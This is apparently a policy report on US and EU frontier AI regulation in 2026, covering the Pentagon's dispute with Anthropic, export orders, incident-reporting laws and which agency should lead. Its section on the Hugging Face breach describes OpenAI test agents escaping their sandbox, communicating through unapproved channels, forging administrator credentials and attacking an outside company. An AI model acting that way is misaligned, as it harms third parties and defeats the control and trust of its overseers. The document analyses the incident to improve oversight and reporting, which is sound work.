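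The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

Thresholds like these are easy to check and would spare most small companies, but they measure a company's size rather than what its model can do. A developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply could fall below both. The revenue threshold might also cover a large company that only sells products built on other developers' models.

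The proposal also has to carefully define what counts as failing the review. The government wants models that can find software flaws, so rejecting every model with that ability would exclude some of the most useful ones. It would make more sense to fail a developer for weak safeguards, poor protection of the model weights or incomplete test results.

A foreign developer that sells nothing to the US government would lose nothing by ignoring the review.

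### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far the government can go in using the loss of contracts as a penalty. It began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

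In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose government systems to threats such as spying or sabotage. It is unrelated to critical-infrastructure designation.

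Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different routes for judicial review, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), and it got opposite results.

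In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one of the statutes was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not let it respond beforehand. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum. The government had relied on the idea that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon installed it, which turned out to be false. The Pentagon had also given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while similar usage limits were in place.

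The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

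The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible, because a company that cannot alter an installed model still designs the next version. The rulings have different practical effects. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the California ruling, still in effect in late September, struck down Hegseth's much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

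The case isn't over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit, on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the California case, observers expected the government to appeal (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

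The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is a poor model for improving security. Anthropic could have avoided it by dropping two usage limits, while protecting its systems better would not have met Hegseth's demand. The Pentagon did have a legitimate interest in a supplier whose product would carry out lawful orders, and nobody disputed that it could buy from another company.

The financial pressure was also out of proportion to the original agreement. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most of the pressure from a contract ban can come from its effect on a company's other customers.

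### The June export-licence order

The Commerce Department has used export controls to pressure Anthropic. Mayer Brown confirms that the order of 12 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a transaction, without publishing a rule for everyone else. This letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

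Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals. It also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Another provision it cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but doesn't settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

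Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The order changed a developer's behaviour in 18 days, much faster than a new law or a lawsuit could have. But a penalty works much better as an incentive when companies know in advance how to avoid it, and the order was private, so it gave other developers no standard to meet. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair process.

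### Favouring large companies

Security rules often cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $20 million annual audit (another invented figure) would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. Small health care providers have struggled to complete federally required risk assessments because they lack the expertise. If strict rules drive out smaller developers, the largest ones will face less competition.

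The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, consulted security chiefs in five sectors, and they prefer incentives that vary with risk over uniform mandates. Larry Clinton, the group's president, warns that rules written for big companies can push essential small providers out of a market. An industry group can be expected to prefer incentives, but Clinton also says that there aren't enough competent independent assessors. That shortage is a serious problem for both rewards and penalties if they depend on outside checks.

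The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as the May proposal mostly would. An exemption works for routine paperwork but is risky for dangerous capabilities, because a small developer's model might have them too. A better arrangement would base the duties on what a model can do and have the government pay for small developers' tests.

### Punishing candour

A developer may lose more by reporting a problem than by hiding it. Suppose a company finds a way around its own safeguards and expects a shutdown costing $100 million if it reports this. If it says nothing, there is a one-in-five chance that officials will find out and fine it $300 million, so concealment is cheaper, with an expected cost of $60 million. If officials instead let a company that reports promptly repair the problem under supervision, at a cost of $30 million, reporting becomes cheaper. These figures are invented, but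 any system of penalties should make the expected cost of reporting lower than that of concealment.

A reckless company might exploit leniency by confessing just before officials caught it. The law should therefore reduce penalties for companies that report promptly without excusing the negligence that caused the problem, and it should punish concealment separately.

Public criticism also needs protection. The Pentagon's internal memorandum gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to discuss their models' limits in public. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the September ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to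 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

### Political use

Broad powers that let officials respond quickly to a threat also let them hurt a company they dislike. Judge Lin found that this had happened to Anthropic, partly because the Pentagon's actions made little sense as a response to a threat. Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a risk, and his department kept pursuing a contract with it afterwards.

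The government replies that judges lack the expertise to manage military technology and should be slow to interfere. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it said the financial harm to one company mattered less than letting the Pentagon secure AI technology during a war. That argument is strong when officials need to act first in a real emergency, but much weaker when the dispute is over contract terms that both sides had been negotiating for months.

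Courts can correct an abuse, but companies can't count on them to do so quickly or consistently. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions within a month, but her final ruling took six months, and another court then upheld the parallel designation.

Congress could reduce the danger by requiring agencies to publish their criteria before using them and to apply them to every developer. A company should get the evidence and a chance to answer before it loses business, or within days afterwards if the threat is urgent. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could have easily cleared up the Pentagon's mistake about its technology if anyone had asked. Officials negotiating a contract with a company should not help decide whether to penalise it. Any exclusion should expire unless the agency renews it with fresh reasons.

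## Writing a mandatory reporting rule

A developer may not disclose a problem even when hiding it would do the company more harm, because its lawyers are nervous or because nobody there has recognised the problem. Mandatory transparency legally requires developers to publish or report specified facts about their models, safeguards or incidents. Drafters of such a rule must decide who has to report, what triggers a report, when it is due, where it goes, who else may see it, and what the penalty is for breaking the rule.

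### The federal duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

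In September 2024 the department proposed collecting this information every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty rested on the president's reading of the Defense Production Act, so the next president could end it without Congress. A drafter who wants a reporting duty to last needs Congress or a state legislature to pass it into law.

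### The rules that count now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is the only American law written for frontier AI that already requires incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows most of California's definitions but sets shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

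Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law's reporting deadlines match New York's, the Daily Herald reported. Most of the law also starts on 1 January 2027, but the audit duties have a separate start date (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets deadlines in days for those reports.

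Two federal measures complete the list. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is law, but companies do not have to report under it until CISA's rule takes effect. Brown, Brown and White (2026) wrote in September that the final rule was expected in the autumn. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is still a bill. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no progress beyond the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

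| Rule | Who must report | What sets off a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
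| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | Significant safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
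| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Companies that signed | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As under the act |
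| CIRCIA (awaiting its rule) | Certain companies in the 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that Commerce designates | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Commerce, which tells congressional leaders within 48 hours in the gravest cases and 30 days in others |

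### Who has to report

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest test to apply. Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will use and can tell whether the law applies. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, which stops a company from staying under the threshold by splitting up the work.

The drawback of a computing threshold is that better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders could check.

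Revenue thresholds exempt small companies, but they can also exempt a well-funded developer with little revenue. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a laboratory may raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind one of the proposals for an AI sector, avoids this problem by measuring spending instead. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model at 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The FRONTIER bill in Congress also has an expenditure threshold, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

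The AI Incident Reporting Act would let Commerce choose the thresholds within 180 days and give particular weight to what a model can do. Capability tracks the actual danger most closely, but a developer that never tested its model might never learn whether the law applied.

It makes sense to use a threshold of computing power or spending to determine which companies must test their models and keep records, and a threshold of tested capability to determine what they must report. A developer below the first threshold should also have to report if it discovers that its model can do something on the government's list.

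### What sets off a report

SB 53 has four reporting triggers, and only the fourth can be met without harm. The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The third is loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

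These triggers are clear, but they leave out some serious security failures. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights and used them quietly for espionage, SB 53 would not require an incident report, because nobody had been hurt. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report for the theft itself, and even for an attempt with a credible prospect of success. Three of the FRONTIER bill's four triggers also require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

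Moran's bill would also require developers to report near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. For example, someone might get past the safeguards but have no wish to hurt anyone. Companies rarely volunteer this information because nothing visible has gone wrong, but it is very useful to other developers with the same weakness.

### When the clock starts

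The event that starts a deadline matters more than the deadline's length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates for three weeks before formally concluding that an incident occurred might comply in California but be more than two weeks late in New York.

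Neither law specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In a company with thousands of employees, an engineer may see the evidence long before anyone responsible for legal reports hears of it. A rule should therefore start that period when any employee with safety or security duties has the relevant facts, and require companies to tell those employees whom to call.

Short deadlines work only if the first report can be incomplete. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Both let the developer amend the report later. Moran's bill requires supplementary reports as important facts emerge.

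### Who receives a report, and who else can see it

Reports go to the emergency services office in California, the financial regulator in New York, and, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. These offices can alert police and hospitals, but they cannot compare a report with classified intelligence about foreign hackers. California and New York allow their offices to pass reports to the federal government. Moran's bill would let Commerce share reports directly with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

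A mandatory reporting rule should set separate requirements for what is made public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. It exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, but the emergency services office must publish an annual summary of them without company names from January 2027. New York's office must do the same from 2028. Outsiders will then see roughly how many incidents there were and of what kind, but they probably won't learn enough to judge how well a particular company behaved.

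Protection from lawsuits is harder to get right. Moran's bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, and would stop governments from using the information to regulate that developer. It makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A victim could still sue using evidence from other sources.

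This is generous, but reasonable in exchange for candour as long as the exceptions are kept. An official who learned from a report that a model was helping someone build a weapon would have to be free to act on it. ARI would give less protection: it would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but would not give immunity for whatever the disclosure revealed.

### What a breach costs

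Fines in the state laws are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 per cent of that revenue. If the developer had a one-in-five chance of being caught hiding an incident, the expected fine would be $200,000, far less than a delayed release would probably cost.

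In both states, every developer above 10^26 operations must report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million per violation and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence, so a report 30 days late could cost $60 million. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CIRCIA has no comparable fine for a late report, but CISA can demand the information, issue a subpoena, and ask the attorney general to enforce the subpoena in court.

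Daily penalties give a company a reason to report even after it has missed the deadline. But they work only if someone might discover the missed report, and that person is often an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

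### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some agents that got stuck found a way out, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for the answers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

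According to Hugging Face's timeline, relayed in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, from the first recovered action early on 9 July until the company cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part.

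Neither company reported any deaths or injuries. The table counts OpenAI's deadlines from 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the breach.

| Rule | Did it apply in July 2026? | Would the incident have qualified? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Arguably, as deception by a model | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it starts in 2027 | Arguably, for the same reason | 23 July |
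| Illinois SB 315 | No, it starts in 2027 | Arguably | 23 July |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubtful for the research model | 25 July, under the code |
| CIRCIA | No, CISA had not finished the rule | Yes, if Hugging Face were a covered company | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No, it was a bill | Almost certainly | 27 July |

Under California's SB 53, the answer depends on the fourth trigger, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents communicated through channels OpenAI had not approved and forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception to get around controls. The law excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure attacks on assigned targets, not on its own systems or on Hugging Face. A lawyer could still argue that the agents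 bypassed the controls without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The second argument would be harder to make because OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for the world.

Another provision of SB 53 fits the research model better. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could have covered a model that no customer would ever see. But they are only as good as the assessments behind them, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the agents were doing until late July.

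In Europe, the closest match is the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market and largely exempts research before that point, so it might not have covered the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but its agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for not reporting, because its power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026.

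CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the victim, so in this incident the duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, if it met the final rule's criteria. OpenAI might have owed a report too, because the agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. But OpenAI would have reported only as a victim. CIRCIA has no category for the company whose model carried out the intrusion, and critical-infrastructure designation leaves the same gap.

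Moran's bill fits the incident best. It covers a model that circumvents safeguards or gains unauthorised access to systems, and separately covers capabilities that could help with serious cyber operations. Its exception for evaluations applies only if the test alone brought out the behaviour, the model was not in commercial use, and the behaviour did not suggest what the model would do in commercial use. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the first condition because its agents had behaved similarly during training. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Moran introduced it, Commerce would have had until 22 December to choose the covered models.

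All these deadlines look easy to meet, because OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. But an internal team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board. If the team's observation in May had started the seven-day clock in Moran's bill, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the breach.

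No one can know whether a report in June would have prevented anything, but whoever wrote it would have had to ask what the agents were doing and whether the people running the next test knew.

### Reporting a capability before anything goes wrong

Defenders may need a warning before there is any incident to report. A capability report can provide one because it describes what a model can do, whereas an incident report describes something that has already happened.

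Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. During the month or so that Anthropic tested it before the announcement, SB 53 would have required no incident report, because the model had not hurt anyone with its hacking skill or deceived Anthropic. The law required a public summary of risk assessments, but only by the time Anthropic gave the model to outside users. Moran's bill would have required a report to Commerce within seven days after Anthropic recognised the capability. If Anthropic had recognised it a week into testing, the government would have had about two weeks' notice before the announcement.

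The European rules fall between these. The Commission learns from a notification at 10^25 operations that a large model exists, but learns little about what it can do. Companies that signed the code must also give the EU AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time it goes on the market.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress fund a clearinghouse for capability reports in the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. The clearinghouse would also share information about defensive capabilities, so a software maker could learn about a danger and a tool for dealing with it from the same report.

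Capability reports are harder to define than incident reports, and the text of Moran's bill has problems that Congress could easily fix. The bill starts the reporting period when reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability builds up over months, so the date of a test result would be a better starting point. The bill also applies only to models that Commerce has designated, which may leave out a model that is still in training. Coverage should be automatic once a model crosses the threshold.

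The third problem is that the bill would require a report on a model that can speed up AI research only if the model showed this ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally ask a model to help with their work, so a company could automate most of its laboratory without having to report it.

### Disclosing how AI builds new models

A developer that uses AI to do much of its research may produce the next dangerous capability faster than officials can revise their tests. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework that would require companies to tell the federal government what part AI plays in developing new models. ARI had described such a duty in detail in its August blueprint.

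The blueprint copies the system that American public companies use to inform investors. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter and another within four business days of discovering a major change in how far AI had automated its research. The reports would rely on figures that an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power used for work that AI does on its own. Estimates of how many hours of human labour the AI had replaced would only supplement these figures, because companies could too easily skew them.

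Developers would also report how closely people supervise the work, including the share of AI outputs that a person examines. That figure alone could mislead, since someone can click "approve" a thousand times a day. ARI therefore proposes a fuller test of oversight, based on whether people can and do step in before the AI's work goes into use, whether the volume of work leaves them time to assess each action, whether they have enough information to judge its safety, and whether the review process gives them real control over decisions.

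ARI gives this subject its own reporting duty partly because the companies that hold the evidence have good commercial reasons to keep it private. People disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or soon stall. Quarterly figures from several developers would help settle the question and let officials judge whether a two-year or even an annual planning cycle still made sense.

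The figures would be hard to compare at first. One developer might count an AI agent that writes code overnight as working on its own, while another might not because an engineer reads the code in the morning. ARI would leave such definitions to the regulator. ARI would also protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith and penalise those that knowingly file false statements or fail to keep records. Public summaries would cover only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight.

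### Objections

It is fair to object to vague definitions. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's act in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act closely follows California's definitions. It is clearer mostly because it ties reports to deaths and enormous losses, so whether an event like the Hugging Face breach must be reported now depends on one debatable trigger.

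A rule can be precise without waiting for harm if it lists events that a busy engineer would recognise. For example:

- A model gains access to a computer that its developer did not authorise it to use.
- An outsider copies the model weights, or comes close to doing so.
- A model completes a task on the government's list that none of the developer's earlier models could complete.
- Someone gets past the safeguards on one of those tasks in a released model.

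The first of these would have covered OpenAI's agents in May, without any argument about deception or catastrophic risk.

Too many reports would be as useless as too few. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the July intrusion, and an official needs a single account of them. Moran's bill could produce too many reports because it covers any behaviour that suggests a model is trying to deceive its operators, which a large developer may see many times during training. The bill requires Commerce to minimise duplication, but the department would need a practical way to do it. Developers could log minor cases and send a quarterly summary, but report quickly when a model reaches an outside system or does something new. Repeated cases with the same cause could go in one report.

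Capability reports need a similar limit. By late 2026 most new frontier models can find software flaws, so a rule that only required reporting whether a model has this ability would produce the same answer almost every time. Officials need to know what has changed since the last report.

Disclosure could help attackers, but the risk is manageable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies remove details from published documents to protect cybersecurity or national security, if they explain the omission where possible and keep the full version for five years. Confidential reports would be as tempting to steal as Gold Eagle's store of unrepaired flaws, and three states and a federal department may soon hold copies. The working attack should therefore stay on the developer's machines, where inspectors can examine it.

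Staying silent about an incident can also help attackers. For a week after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face did not know where they had come from. An office that had received reports from both Hugging Face and OpenAI might have linked the reports sooner, though OpenAI would first have had to recognise that its agents had been attacking outsiders.

For small firms, the main cost of a reporting rule is the monitoring and skilled staff needed to notice an incident, not the reporting form. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. ARI notes that only the largest training runs reach 10^26 operations, so these laws affect few small companies anyway. Cost would become a stronger objection if lawmakers switched to capability thresholds without paying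 for small developers' tests.

Conflict between state and federal rules may be the hardest of these problems to solve, because it is partly a dispute over who should regulate. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that a draft federal bill could override all three state frontier laws. If Congress did that without creating an equally strong federal duty, it would reduce developers' paperwork but leave officials with less information.

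California and New York can each accept a federal report in place of the state one if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter, though New York also requires a copy at the same time. Moran's bill has no clause overriding state law, so it would depend on these provisions to avoid duplicate reports. Its seven-day deadline would probably satisfy California, which allows 15 days, but not New York, which allows 72 hours. Congress could remove most of the duplication by requiring a brief first report within 72 hours and allowing more time for the detailed account.

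## Deciding which body leads and what it may order

When the US government stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, one Commerce Department office had the power to act and another, CAISI, had the testers. Better tests and faster reports won't fix this split unless one body receives the results, has the authority to act on them, and has to defend its decision afterwards.

A body with that job could need several powers, and some do much more damage than others if officials are wrong:

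- It could demand access to a model and its test results. A mistaken demand wastes some staff time and puts sensitive information in one more place.
- It could require a repair, such as stronger safeguards or better protection of the model weights.
- It could hold a release for a fixed period, which costs the developer revenue and keeps a useful tool from defenders.
- It could stop training or shut down a model already in use. Customers might then lose a service overnight, as Anthropic's did in June.

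Officials should need stronger evidence to shut a model down than to delay it. They shouldn't need any evidence of danger to get access, because they would find that evidence by testing the model.

### How the candidates compare

The table gives rough judgements, based largely on what each agency did in 2026.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Power over developers | Independence | Trust from industry |
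|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Strong on defending networks, weaker on testing models | Good on cyber threats | None over releases | Part of Homeland Security | Good with security researchers, but staff cuts have strained it |
| CAISI | Tests models for cyber and biological risks | Some classified testing | None | Part of Commerce, which also promotes business | Agreements with five large developers |
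| National Security Agency (NSA) | Very strong on cyber | The best of the group | Decides which models are covered, but can't block them | Also spies on foreign networks | Large developers cooperate, under unpublished rules |
| Treasury | Strong on finance, little record of testing models | Good on financial threats | Little, though it has power over banks | Contains a bank regulator | Banks fear that regulators will see their reports |
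| New regulator | Would have to recruit | Depends on clearances | Whatever Congress grants | Depends on who can dismiss its head | None yet |

CISA's budget is large relative to its AI work. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal year 2027, around $77 million more than the year before, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The proposal includes more than $60 million to hire for critical positions and at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing, mainly to help civilian agencies protect themselves. The NSA's budget is classified, and Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies no new money to review models.

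CAISI is the natural body to do the testing, but it is small. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls it "a bit player" in the current debates and notes that Britain's equivalent is far larger and more powerful. CAISI also lacks a secure legal footing. DLA Piper explains that a June draft bill would have written it into law and had the commerce secretary appoint its director.

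The size of the testing body matters because a rule that requires testing before release is weak if the testers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about CAISI. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors, since with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review.

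The NSA has the clearances and hacking skill, but it has a conflict of interest. If its testers learned that a model could break into software used by a foreign army, the agency might prefer to keep the method secret and use it. The NSA also has no special expertise in biology. It should therefore run the classified cyber tests but not be the only agency that decides what to do about the results.

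A new agency could avoid some of these conflicts, but would take time to build. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the most ambitious version, a National AI Charter Authority funded by fees from the companies it licensed. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress. That would make each approval political, and Congress has no way to test a model.

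The best available arrangement is probably to leave testing with CAISI and the NSA, leave warnings with CISA and the sector agencies, and have one named official at Commerce issue orders. Commerce already contains CAISI and the export-control bureau. The drawback is political control, since the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who also promotes the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Publishing the reasons for each order and having a court review it quickly would help whoever holds the job.

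### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has so far chosen a coordinating group instead of a regulator. On 4 October 2026 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses his preferred term for AI. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, with no background in technology.

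The other named leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the group, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of these people runs CISA, CAISI or the NSA, although Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

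The group has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group adopted a charter at its first meeting and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. If somebody combines the three studies, the result will be close to a cross-domain assessment.

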